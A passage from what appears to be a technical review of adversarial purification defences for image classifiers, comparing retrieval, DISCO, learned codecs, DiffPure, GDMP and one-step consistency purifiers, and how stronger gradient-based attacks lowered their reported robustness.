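The database of 1 billion images did better than the one with 50 billion, partly because the larger one had to store cruder features. Among databases of equal size, selecting images by hashtag added 1 to 4 percentage points, and each doubling in size added roughly the same number of points.

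Neither attacker knew about the lookup. The lookup's weak point is its feature extractor, a neural network much like the classifier. Dubey and colleagues wrote an attack that pushes the input's features away from those of its 50 nearest neighbours, so that the search returns other photographs. When the attacker had the defender's own database, the defence provided only limited robustness. It remained effective when the two databases shared few images, but accuracy fell quickly as the overlap grew. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that this is security by obfuscation, but argue that it may be practical because outsiders would struggle to collect the same hundreds of millions of images.

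That may be too optimistic. The attack used the neighbours only to decide where to push the features, and it took just ten steps. A stronger attack could push the features towards those of any photograph of another class, without any knowledge of the database.

### DISCO: repairing one pixel at a time

Ho and Vasconcelos (2022) argue in *DISCO* that a purifier doesn't need to model whole images. An invisible perturbation doesn't change an image's overall structure, so modelling small neighbourhoods of natural images, given the attacked version, should be enough.

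DISCO's encoder, made of 15 blocks with two convolutional layers each, computes 64 features for every pixel. A small network called the local implicit module then predicts the colour of one point at a time, using the point's position relative to the nearest pixel and the features of that pixel and its eight neighbours. "Implicit" means that the network represents the image as a function of continuous coordinates, so DISCO can produce output at any resolution. The method is less local than the module's name suggests, because with the usual 3-by-3 filters, the encoder's 30 layers reach 30 pixels in every direction, which covers most of a CIFAR-10 image.

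For training, Ho and Vasconcelos attacked 50,000 images with PGD at 8/255 and minimized

$$\|g(x_{\text{adv}})-x\|_1,$$

the summed colour differences between the purified image and the clean original. The network has only 1.6 million parameters.

DISCO therefore learns from attacks, unlike Defense-GAN and PixelDefend, and it seems to depend on them heavily. In *IRAD*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2023) built a similar purifier that also shifts the points at which it samples the image. Under attacks that targeted only the classifier, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 0.1% when they trained the purifier's reconstruction network on clean images alone, 24% when they trained it to remove random Gaussian noise, and 77% when they trained it to remove PGD perturbations. Such a network apparently learns more about what attacks look like than about what natural images look like.

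*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) reports a result that fits this reading. A DISCO trained on CIFAR-10's small images protected an ImageNet classifier almost as well as a DISCO trained on ImageNet, with robust accuracy of 69% compared with 70% for perturbations of up to 4/255.

Chen and Lu also explain why DISCO does little harm to clean images, although the loss doesn't include them. A clean image and its attacked copy are nearly identical, so the network should change both in nearly the same way, subtracting a perturbation from the clean image even though it has none. To simulate this without a purifier, they moved clean CIFAR-10 images one step in the direction opposite to an attack. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, almost exactly the accuracy Ho and Vasconcelos measured for that classifier when DISCO processed the images first. On CIFAR-100,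 a version of the benchmark with 100 classes, Chen and Lu found DISCO more accurate on attacked images (77%) than on clean ones (70%).

### DISCO against attackers who know about it

DISCO kept 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when AutoAttack targeted the classifier without DISCO, and its clean accuracy was 89%. Cao and colleagues, Chen and Lu, and Yeh, Yu and Lu (2024, *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*) all repeated this test and got 85% or 86%. Ho and Vasconcelos compared their 86% with the 67% of a leading adversarially trained model, but the attacks on that model were computed on its own gradients, while the attacks on DISCO did not take DISCO into account.

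Once the attacker included the purifier, the results were much lower and varied more:

| Tested by | Attack | Data | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Vasconcelos | BPDA | CIFAR-10 | about 47% |
| Yeh and colleagues | BPDA | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cao and colleagues | BPDA | CIFAR-10 | 23% |
| Cao and colleagues | BPDA | CIFAR-100 | 17% |
| Cao and colleagues | BPDA | ImageNet | 0.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | AutoAttack on purifier and classifier together | CIFAR-10 | 0% |

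Cao and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, IRAD, and used a different classifier from the other two groups. However, IRAD did no better in the last test. It kept 74% accuracy under BPDA but 0% when AutoAttack targeted the whole system, so a good BPDA score is very weak evidence that a purifier of this kind is robust.

This also undermines the remedy that Ho and Vasconcelos proposed, running the image through DISCO several times. Five stages raised accuracy to 58%, but this was again measured under BPDA. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) describes a version of BPDA for purifiers that work in steps, which averages the gradients at the intermediate images instead of using only the gradient at the final one. The DISCO cascade produces an intermediate image after every stage, so the same attack should be possible against it.

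Ho and Vasconcelos also suggest choosing the number of stages at random for each image. When the attacker prepared for two stages, accuracy was 52% if the defender used two, 55% if the defender used one and 60% if the defender used three. The gains are small, and an attacker could average over the possible numbers of stages, much as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet's autoencoders.

Yeh and colleagues trained DISCO to overshoot the clean image by one step in the direction opposite to the attack. This raised accuracy under BPDA from 47% to 56%. They caution that their full defence, which adds a diffusion model, may be less robust than measured because the attacks only approximated its gradient.

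### Compression and realistic detail

Lossy compression discards details that people hardly notice, and these may include the perturbation. Researchers have proposed JPEG as a defence for about a decade, although a differentiable version of JPEG lets attackers bypass it. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested learned codecs, in which one neural network encodes the image compactly and another reconstructs it. Training such a codec minimizes

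$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{rate}}+\lambda\,\mathcal D-\beta\,\mathcal R .$$

The rate is the number of bits in the code. The distortion $\mathcal D$ is the average distance between an image and its reconstruction. The realism $\mathcal R$ is high when the reconstructions have nearly the same distribution as natural images.

Minimizing distortion conflicts with producing realistic images. If the code doesn't record the exact leaves on a tree, the reconstruction with the lowest distortion is a green blur, roughly the average of all the possible leaves, while a codec trained for realism generates plausible leaves.

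Two of the codecs, MRIC and CRDR, have a realism setting, so Räber and colleagues could vary realism within a single network. They placed each codec in front of a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet and ran several attacks:

- PGD with the full gradient, usually for ten steps;
- BPDA with the identity as the stand-in;
- BPDA with a U-Net, an image-to-image network that they trained to imitate the codec;
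- an attack that tries to make the codec distort the image as much as possible;
- PGD with gradients from the same codec at a different realism setting.

The table gives accuracy under the most damaging attack in each case. MRIC was tested only against the attacks that use the codec's own gradients.

| Codec | Clean accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70% | 5% | 0.2% | 0% |
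| ELIC | 60% | 16% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Hyperprior | 79% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| HiFiC (Hyperprior trained for realism) | 62% | 12% | 7% | 2% |
| MRIC, low realism | 53% | 27% | 12% | 3% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63% | 39% | 21% | 6% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46% | 16% | 9% | 3% |
| CRDR, high realism | 62% | 35% | 21% | 8% |

Räber and colleagues give two reasons why realism helps. Blur and compression artefacts make an image unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so it is easier to push into the wrong class. The invented detail may also hide what remains of the perturbation.

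The first reason also affects clean accuracy, which is 16 points higher for realistic CRDR than for the blurred version. This difference explains only some of the gap under attack, since at 4/255 the realistic version kept 56% of its clean accuracy and the blurred version kept 35%. The comparison between Hyperprior and HiFiC is less informative because Hyperprior may have failed by removing too little. Its high clean accuracy suggests that it hardly changed the images.

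Ten steps of PGD were too few to measure robustness, because accuracy at 4/255 fell further with 400 steps, from 36% to 19% for realistic CRDR and from 16% to 8% for blurred CRDR. Realism still helped, but 19% is well below the accuracy of existing robust classifiers. Räber and colleagues tested eleven of the best from a public leaderboard, which kept 58% to 71% accuracy at 4/255 without a purifier. Adding realistic CRDR lowered the accuracy of all eleven on both clean and attacked images.

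### Checking for hidden gradients

Codecs can also look robust because their gradients are useless to an attacker, as Hyperprior's were. Its accuracy was 79% after 400 steps of full-gradient PGD at 4/255, and it was also 79% when Räber and colleagues replaced the gradient with random noise. BPDA with the U-Net reduced accuracy to 1%.

Running JPEG repeatedly had a similar effect. The same group claimed in an earlier paper that repeated compression strengthens the defence. With 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy under PGD was 68% when the attack differentiated through all 50 rounds, but 7% when it differentiated through only one.

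CRDR passed most of these checks. Its accuracy fell to about 1% when the budget rose to 16/255 and PGD ran for 400 steps, which would not happen if the gradients were useless. Räber and colleagues also mapped how the loss varies around attacked images and found a much more jagged surface with CRDR than without it, but the surface was no more jagged at high realism than at low realism.

Some gradient masking probably remains. At 8/255, gradients from a less realistic setting reduced realistic CRDR's accuracy to 21%, while its own gradients reduced it to 24%. Blurred CRDR was most vulnerable to its own gradients. At 16/255 and with few steps, the U-Net's gradients also worked better than the true ones. Realism appears to improve robustness, but better attacks may shrink that advantage.

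Perfect realism does not guarantee an ideal defence, although Räber and colleagues suggest that it would provide one because every output would lie on the manifold. Their definition of realism concerns reconstructions as a group, so a codec that returned a random photograph for every input would be perfectly realistic but useless. A codec that was also faithful to its input would still be open to attacks along the manifold.

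### What each method assumes and what the attacker needs

Retrieval works only if the database contains images similar to any input and the feature extractor can still find them after an attack. DISCO relies on future perturbations resembling those in its training data, and Ho and Vasconcelos had not tested it against adversarial patches, which look quite different. Codecs work only if the detail they generate can replace the original without changing the class. This is risky for ImageNet, where telling two dog breeds apart may depend on fur texture.

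The defenses also differ in what an attacker needs to know. Successful attacks on retrieval required the feature extractor and much of the database, both of which a company can keep private. The attack that reduced DISCO's accuracy to zero required the purifier's weights. An attacker without them could train a copy on 50,000 attacked images, and perturbations made against the copy might also work against the original.

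Codecs are the hardest of these defenses to protect by secrecy, because the U-Net attack needs only examples of their inputs and outputs. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attack reduced accuracy to 0.2% with JPEG and 5% with ELIC, both lower than under ten steps of PGD with the true gradients. With realistic CRDR, accuracy was 27%, only slightly higher than the 24% under PGD.

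## DiffPure: adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model

DiffPure adds random noise to the input and removes it with a pretrained diffusion model, rather than searching for a natural image near the input. Nie and colleagues introduced it in 2022 and reported higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than the best comparable adversarially trained classifiers, which had outperformed earlier purifiers. Later tests produced lower figures. Lee and Kim (2023) measured 47% on CIFAR-10 in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, compared with the 71% that Nie and colleagues had reported.

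### The algorithm

DiffPure treats every image the same way, since the defender doesn't know which ones an attacker has changed. With pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, it works as follows:

1. Add noise to the input $x_a$ up to the level $t^*$ in a single jump, $x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$, where $\alpha=e^{-\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds}$ and $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise.
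2. Solve the reverse equation from $t^*$ back to 0 in steps of $h=0.001$. Each step replaces $x$ with $x+\beta(t)\big[\tfrac12x+s_\theta(x,t)\big]h+\sqrt{\beta(t)h}\,z$, where $s_\theta$ is the score model and $z$ is fresh noise.
3. Pass the result to the unmodified classifier.

At $t^*=0.1$, the loop runs 100 times and evaluates the score model each time. Purifying and classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 10.6 seconds on a V100 GPU, compared with 0.055 seconds for the classifier alone.

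Nie and colleagues used existing diffusion models, including the score-based model of Song and colleagues for CIFAR-10. Their procedure resembles *SDEdit* (2021), a method for editing images, but using it as a defence and attacking it with full gradients were new. They computed these gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards instead of storing every denoising step, but the gradients later turned out to be inaccurate.

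### Two theorems and their limits

One of the paper's two theorems concerns the noising stage. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising to level $t$, and $q_t$ the distribution of attacked images after the same noising. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(p_t\|q_t)$ measures how different the two are, and it is zero only if they are identical. Nie and colleagues prove that

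$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}D_{KL}(p_t\|q_t)=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\;\mathbb E_{p_t}\big\|\nabla\log p_t-\nabla\log q_t\big\|^2\le 0 .$$

Adding noise never makes clean and attacked images easier to tell apart as groups, and the difference between the groups shrinks fastest where their scores differ most.

The theorem doesn't establish how small the divergence is at any particular $t^*$, or that the object in the picture survives. The divergence can't grow under any processing that treats clean and adversarial images alike, even if it replaces every image with a grey square. Matching distributions also don't guarantee correct answers. Suppose an attacker swapped every cat photograph for a dog photograph, and vice versa, in a collection with equal numbers of each. The distributions before and after would be identical, but the classifier would get every image wrong.

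In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) tested the connection between image distributions and robustness using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ. Purification brought the set of attacked images closer to the set of clean ones, but across purifiers and noise levels, a lower FID did not consistently correspond to higher robust accuracy.

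The other theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat x$ can end up from the clean image $x$. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat x-x\|\le\|\epsilon_a\|+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta+\gamma\,C_s,\qquad \gamma=\tfrac12\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds .$$

Here $\epsilon_a$ is the perturbation. The middle term accounts for the random noise from both stages, and $C_\delta$ depends only on the number of pixel values and on $\delta$. The last term accounts for the movement due to the score model, assuming the norm of the score never exceeds $C_s/2$. Both terms grow with $t^*$, which is a reason to add little noise.

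However, this bound is not evidence that purification works, because it includes the full length of the perturbation at every noise level and is lowest at $t^*=0$, when the purifier does nothing. The bound is also very loose. For CIFAR-10 at $t^*=0.1$ and a probability of 95%, the first two terms alone can add up to 31. By comparison, no CIFAR-10 image is more than about 55 from a uniform grey square.

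Purified images end up farther from the clean image than the attacked images were. Liu and Wei attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at 8/255 and measured an average l2 distance from the original of 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after it, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.97 to 0.80. So DiffPure doesn't work by restoring the original image. It can still protect the classifier, because random changes mislead a classifier far less than adversarial ones do.

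### How much of the perturbation the noise hides

The amount of noise at a given $t^*$ depends on the schedule $\beta(t)$, which rises evenly from $\beta_{\min}$ to $\beta_{\max}$. Song and colleagues set these to 0.1 and 20, and both *SDEdit* and *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) list the same values. At $t^*=0.1$,

$$\int_0^{0.1}\beta(s)\,ds=0.1\cdot0.1+\tfrac12\cdot19.9\cdot0.1^2=0.1095,\qquad \alpha=e^{-0.1095}=0.896 .$$

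This is almost exactly the mixture that 100 DDPM steps produce. The image has a weight of 0.95 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the 0.063 perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows.

However, some arithmetic that is not in the paper by Nie and colleagues suggests that the noise does not mask the perturbation. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by the full 0.063 has a length of $0.063\times\sqrt{3072}\approx3.5$, or 3.3 after the image shrinks. The noise is longer, at about 18, but it spreads evenly over 3,072 directions. Its standard deviation along any one of them, including the direction of the perturbation, is only 0.32, so the perturbation is still about ten standard deviations long.

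The two ratios differ because the attacker changes all the values in a coordinated pattern and the noise doesn't. Flipping the sign of each value where that pattern is negative, then averaging, would nearly cancel the noise but preserve the perturbation.

The figure of ten applies to an attacker who uses the whole budget on every value. The PGD perturbations that Liu and Wei measured were about 60% as long, which gives roughly six standard deviations. An l2 budget of 0.5 at $t^*=0.075$ gives about four. On ImageNet, a budget of 4/255 at $t^*=0.15$ gives more than twenty, because the attacker has more pixels to change. To lower the CIFAR-10 figure from ten to one, the defender would have to raise $t^*$ to about 0.5, where the image has a weight of only 0.28.

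Adding noise does not by itself erase a perturbation. Someone who knew the clean image and the perturbation could still detect the perturbation in the noisy image almost every time. The score model is given neither, and it removes the perturbation only to the extent that its noise estimate includes the perturbation. DiffPure's protection therefore depends largely on what this neural network has learned, and an attacker with access to the network's gradients can look for perturbations that it will not remove.

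### The results first reported

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, using full gradients from the adjoint method and averaging over 20 random runs. They ran both the standard version and the version for random defences, and reported the lower accuracy. The last column of the table gives the result for the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture that used no extra training data.

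| Data and budget | Classifier | $t^*$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.1 | 89.0% | 70.6% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.075 | 91.0% | 78.6% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 0.075 | 92.7% | 80.6% | 80.9% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 67.8% | 40.9% | 37.9% |
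| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 0.15 | 71.2% | 44.4% | 39.3% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | DeiT-S | 0.15 | 73.6% | 43.2% | 35.5% |

DiffPure's largest reported gains over adversarial training are 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet. The ImageNet gain came with DeiT-S, a vision transformer.

Some of these gains are uncertain even without the later corrections. Attacking DiffPure took so much compute that each robust accuracy was measured on only 512 images, which gives a standard error of about two points, so the l2 results are a tie. For most comparisons, Nie and colleagues tested the rival models on the same 512 images, but they copied the 35.5% for DeiT-S from an earlier paper by Bai and colleagues. The subset may be slightly easy, since the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 37.9% on it and 35.0% on the full test set. This difference could explain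 part of the 7.68-point gain over DeiT-S.

To compare DiffPure with earlier purifiers, they used the BPDA+EOT attack. DiffPure kept 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 70% for the best earlier purifier. On CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs, they used a larger attack budget of 16/255 and a much higher noise level of $t^*=0.5$. A classifier that detects eyeglasses kept 91% accuracy with DiffPure and 75% with the best GAN-based purifier. For detecting smiles, the figures were 59% and 40%.

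On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's measured accuracy depended heavily on the attack. With the same classifier, budget and noise level, accuracy was 90% when AutoAttack targeted only the classifier, 81% under BPDA with EOT and 71% under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. Accuracy fell by about ten points each time the attacker had better information about the purifier, so there was little reason to assume that 71% was the lowest an attack could push it.

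### Attacks that a defence was not built for

In 2022, Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 against three attacks for which the developer had not prepared, using $t^*=0.125$ each time. Two were AutoAttack, one with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and the other with an l2 budget of 1. The third, StAdv, shifts pixels slightly to new positions instead of changing their colours.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | l-infinity | l2 | StAdv |
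|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on l-infinity attacks | 87% | 49% | 19% | 5% |
| Adversarial training on l2 attacks | 85% | 40% | 48% | 8% |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86% | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 82% | 30% | 35% | 46% |
| DiffPure | 88% | 70% | 71% | 55% |

Perceptual adversarial training aims to protect against many kinds of attack at once. Compared with the best such methods, DiffPure gained 30 points against l-infinity attacks, 36 against l2 attacks and 5 against StAdv. The exact gains depend on the same adjoint gradients as the other results. Still, an ordinary adversarially trained model can drop from 49% to 5% when the attack changes, and a purifier trained only on clean images might avoid this problem.

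The three "unseen" attacks cover only a limited range, since they all make small changes across the whole image. Nie and colleagues warn that DiffPure can't undo changes to an image's overall colours, and it also does badly against adversarial patches.

### Choosing the noise level

Clean accuracy fell steadily as Nie and colleagues raised $t^*$, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The best $t^*$ was between 0.075 and 0.1 for the two norm-bounded attacks on CIFAR-10 and about 0.15 for StAdv. Face images tolerated far more noise, probably because glasses are a large feature of a large image, and the diffusion model can still recover them when the fine detail is gone.

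The defender has to fix $t^*$ before knowing the attack, but the best value also depends on the attack's strength, and one tuned against a weak attack is likely to be too low. Under Lee and Kim's stronger attack on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at around 200 noising steps, equivalent to $t^*=0.2$. In one of their comparisons, it was 45% with 100 steps and 50% with 200. This fits the arithmetic above, since doubling $t^*$ from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts a full-budget perturbation from ten standard deviations to about five.

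Drawing $t^*$ at random for each image helped little, if at all. Robust accuracy was 72.1% with values between 0.085 and 0.115, compared with 70.6% for a fixed $t^*$, but the spread between runs was about 1.5 points. A wider range lowered accuracy to 69.2%.

DiffPure shrinks the image as it adds noise, which keeps the total variance roughly constant. *Purify++* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) instead uses a "variance exploding" process, which adds noise without shrinking the image: $x_t=x_0+\sigma(t)\,\varepsilon$. On MNIST, nearly every noise level gave similar robustness with this process, while only a few levels worked well with DiffPure's.

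Dividing DiffPure's noisy image by its weight $\sqrt\alpha$ gives $x_0+\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}\;\varepsilon$, which is a variance-exploding image, with $\sigma=0.34$ when $t^*=0.1$. Both processes can produce the same mixtures of image and noise, so Zhang and colleagues' argument that shrinking makes different images indistinguishable too quickly can't be the whole explanation. The benefit more likely comes from how the processes space the noise levels along $t$, or from differences between the trained networks.

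Zhang and colleagues also found that a purifier needs fewer denoising steps than an image generator. On CIFAR-10, cutting the steps from 100 to 25 raised the FID of images generated from scratch from 4.2 to 22.4 (higher is worse), but lowered robust accuracy only from 89.3% to 88.0%. However, such high accuracy suggests that the attack was fairly weak, and Lee and Kim found that extra denoising steps improved robustness against PGD with EOT.

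### GDMP: steering towards the input

Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but lets the output differ more from the original picture. In *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this trade-off by steering the denoising towards the input. They reasoned that the attacked image is close to the clean one in pixel values, so an output near the input should also be near the clean image.

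Their purifier, GDMP, compares the partly denoised image $x_t$ with the input noised to the same level, $x_t^{\text{in}}$, and shifts the average of the next denoising step to bring the two closer:

$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t)-s_t\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}D(x_t,x_t^{\text{in}}),\ \Sigma\big).$$

The terms $\mu_\theta$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and variance of an ordinary denoising step, and $D$ is either the mean squared difference between the images or the negative of their structural similarity. The strength of the pull changes along the way:

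$$s_t=a\cdot\frac{3\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\epsilon\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

The numerator is roughly the largest noise value to expect, the denominator is the largest change that remains from the attack, and $a$ is a constant set by hand. The pull is strong while noise hides the perturbation and weakens towards the end, when a strong pull would carry the perturbation from the input into the output. The defender also has to guess the attacker's budget $\epsilon$.

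GDMP purifies the image several times with a little noise each time, instead of once with a lot. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, it ran four rounds, each with 36 noising and 36 denoising steps. Accuracy was 90% at 8/255 when the attacker ignored the purifier, and 80% under BPDA with EOT. On ImageNet, GDMP ran a single round with 45 noising steps, and a ResNet-50 kept 69% accuracy at 4/255 against an attacker who ignored the purifier.

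Lee and Kim then attacked GDMP on CIFAR-10 with PGD and EOT. They computed gradients through a version of the denoising process with fewer steps to fit the calculation into memory.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 75% | 38% |
| Mean squared difference | 90% | 76% | 24% |
| Structural similarity | 94% | 74% | 7% |

The guidance made the defence worse. Pulling the output towards the input preserves the picture, which explains the higher clean accuracy, but it also preserves whatever the attacker has added. Tests with BPDA did not reveal this, as the three versions scored about the same. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), which adapts the amount of noise to each image, follows Lee and Kim in testing GDMP without its guidance.

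### Purification in one step

Ten seconds per image is too slow for a video feed or a busy website. Consistency models can replace the denoising loop with one network evaluation. When DDIM-style denoising adds no fresh noise, it follows a fixed path from each noisy image to a finished one. A consistency model $f$ learns to map any point on the path directly to the path's end, so its outputs must satisfy $f(x_t,t)=f(x_{t'},t')$ for all points on the same path.

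Developers can train such a model from an existing diffusion model by consistency distillation. They add noise to an image and use the diffusion model to take one step back along the path. They then train the new network to give the same output for both points. At the end of the path, where no noise is left, the correct output is the image itself. Because the network learns to match its outputs at neighbouring points, it gradually learns to produce this output from noisier points too.

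Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024), in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, built a purifier called OSCP in this way from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator. It works on a compressed version $z$ of the image, which an encoder produces and a decoder turns back into pixels. They changed the training in one important respect, mixing an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ into the noise:

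$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\varepsilon+\delta).$$

The network thus learns to remove both. A second loss, with a small weight, keeps the output close to the clean image. Lei and colleagues computed the perturbations by attacking a ResNet-50, so OSCP is partly adversarial training and needs some knowledge of attacks. To stop the image from drifting, OSCP also extracts an edge map from the input with a conventional edge detector and uses it to guide the denoising.

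OSCP took about 0.1 seconds to purify an ImageNet picture, compared with 9 seconds for GDMP and 11 for DiffPure on the same processor. Its running time does not depend on the noise level. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and $t^*=0.5$, it took half a second, while DiffPure took twelve minutes.

With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Lei and colleagues reported 78% clean accuracy and 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The 74% seems to be a grey-box score. DiffPure scored 73% on the same test, whereas Nie and colleagues had measured 41% for it with the same type of classifier and the same attack budget when the attack went through the purifier, and 67% when it didn't.

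Most of this performance came from the ready-made consistency model. On a subset of 500 images, that model had a robust accuracy of 72.4% without the new training or the edge maps, compared with 75.0% for the full system, a difference of 13 images.

Lei and colleagues also ran Diff-PGD, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, for ten steps at 8/255. OSCP kept 59% accuracy with a ResNet-50 and 34% with a vision transformer, while DiffPure kept 54% and 17%. Some of OSCP's advantage may come from extra noise, since it ran at $t^*=0.25$ and DiffPure at 0.1. Lei and colleagues did not average the attack over random runs, reasoning that the one-step denoiser is deterministic. But OSCP adds random noise before denoising, so an attack with averaging might reduce accuracy further.

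A fast purifier is also easier to attack. DiffPure was so hard to attack with exact gradients because its denoising loop requires a lot of computation and memory. When purification takes only one network evaluation, an attacker can compute exact gradients by ordinary backpropagation and run hundreds of attack steps instead of ten.

Later purifiers also use one-step models. *DBLP* (2025) distils a consistency model along paths from an attacked image to a clean one, and guides it with edge maps at several scales. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) uses a consistency model as a fast image generator and optimizes its latent vector, much as Defense-GAN did with a GAN.

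## Testing DiffPure again with accurate gradients

The 71% that Nie and colleagues reported for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 depended on gradients from the adjoint method. From 2023 onwards, several groups repeated the test with better gradients, and most measured between 45% and 51%.

### A chain of a hundred networks

Let $u_{100}$ be the noised image and $u_0$ the purified one, with step $k$ of the denoising loop computing $u_{k-1}=F_k(u_k)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is

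$$\nabla_x L=\sqrt{\alpha}\;J_{100}^\top J_{99}^\top\cdots J_1^\top\,\nabla_{u_0}L,$$

where $J_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of step $k$ and $\sqrt\alpha$ is the image's weight after noising. Ordinary backpropagation works through this product from right to left. To do so, it needs the activations of every layer from every step, and each step runs a network with tens of layers. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes of memory.

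The attack is also slow. By one estimate, a PGD attack with 200 steps and 20 random runs per step takes almost ten days on one A100 processor if each purification calls the network 30 times. DiffPure calls it 100 times, so at that rate the attack would take about a month.

The gradient is a product over many steps, so it can also become very small or very large. Over a hundred steps, reducing small changes by 5% at each step would multiply the gradient by about 0.006, while enlarging them by 5% would multiply it by about 131. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) lists this as one of three obstacles, alongside memory and the randomness of the purifier.

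### The adjoint method and its numerical error

The adjoint method avoids the memory problem by treating denoising as a continuous process, $du/dt=f(u,t)$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image at time $t$, written $a(t)$, then obeys an equation of its own:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\Big)^{\!\top}a .$$

A numerical solver runs this equation backward from the purified image to the noised one. It recomputes the intermediate images by solving the denoising equation in reverse, so it stores almost nothing.

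The result would be exact if the steps were infinitely small, but with finite steps the reversed solution doesn't retrace the original path. Suppose $f=-2u$ and the step size is 0.1. A forward step takes $u$ from 1 to 0.8, but a backward step uses the slope at 0.8 and arrives at 0.96 instead of 1. The solver then evaluates the next derivative at the wrong image, and these errors can build up over many steps.

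Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure using PGD with EOT, changing only how the gradients were computed. DiffPure kept 74% accuracy with adjoint gradients and 47% with their approximation. They also tested a version that adds no fresh noise while denoising and takes only ten steps, few enough to compute exact gradients by ordinary backpropagation. Accuracy was 70% with adjoint gradients and 36% with exact ones, so nearly half of the apparent robustness in that test came from numerical error.

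The same thing happened with SODEF, a defence that builds a differential equation into the classifier. The classifier alone had 54% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 58% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but with exact gradients accuracy fell to 49%, lower than with no defence.

### Attacking through a shorter purifier

Lee and Kim's approximation, called the surrogate process, removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker uses ordinary backpropagation to compute gradients through a purifier with 20 denoising steps, then tests the finished perturbation against the real purifier, which takes 100 steps.

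The attack worked better the closer the surrogate was to the real purifier. DiffPure's accuracy was 63% with a 4-step surrogate, 50% with 10 steps and 47% with 20. For the version without fresh noise, a 4-step surrogate worked almost as well as exact gradients, with accuracy at 36.4% compared with 36.0%.

The choice of attack also mattered. With the same 20-step surrogate, DiffPure kept 64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 47% under PGD, so Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT for evaluating diffusion purifiers. AutoAttack may be weaker here because it adjusts its step size according to whether the loss is improving, which is hard to judge when every evaluation is random.

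These results reversed the comparison with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The best adversarially trained network of the same architecture in the paper's table kept 63% accuracy under AutoAttack, 16 points more than DiffPure kept under PGD. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, DiffPure kept 34%, compared with 61% for the best adversarially trained network. Combining the two approaches didn't help. One adversarially trained classifier kept 69% accuracy alone, 58% behind a purifier with 100 noising steps, and 53% behind one with 200.

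The correction was much smaller elsewhere. Lee and Kim measured 79% on CIFAR-10 for an l2 budget of 0.5, the same as Nie and colleagues. They measured 39% with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compared with the original 41%, though this attack ran for only 20 steps.

They also proposed a stronger purifier, which runs eight rounds of noising and denoising, starting with four light rounds of 30 steps and ending with two heavy rounds of 125. It takes the most frequent label from ten runs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56%, nine points above DiffPure but below adversarial training. The attack used a surrogate with only three rounds and seven network calls, so 56% may overstate the purifier's robustness.

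### Storing images instead of activations

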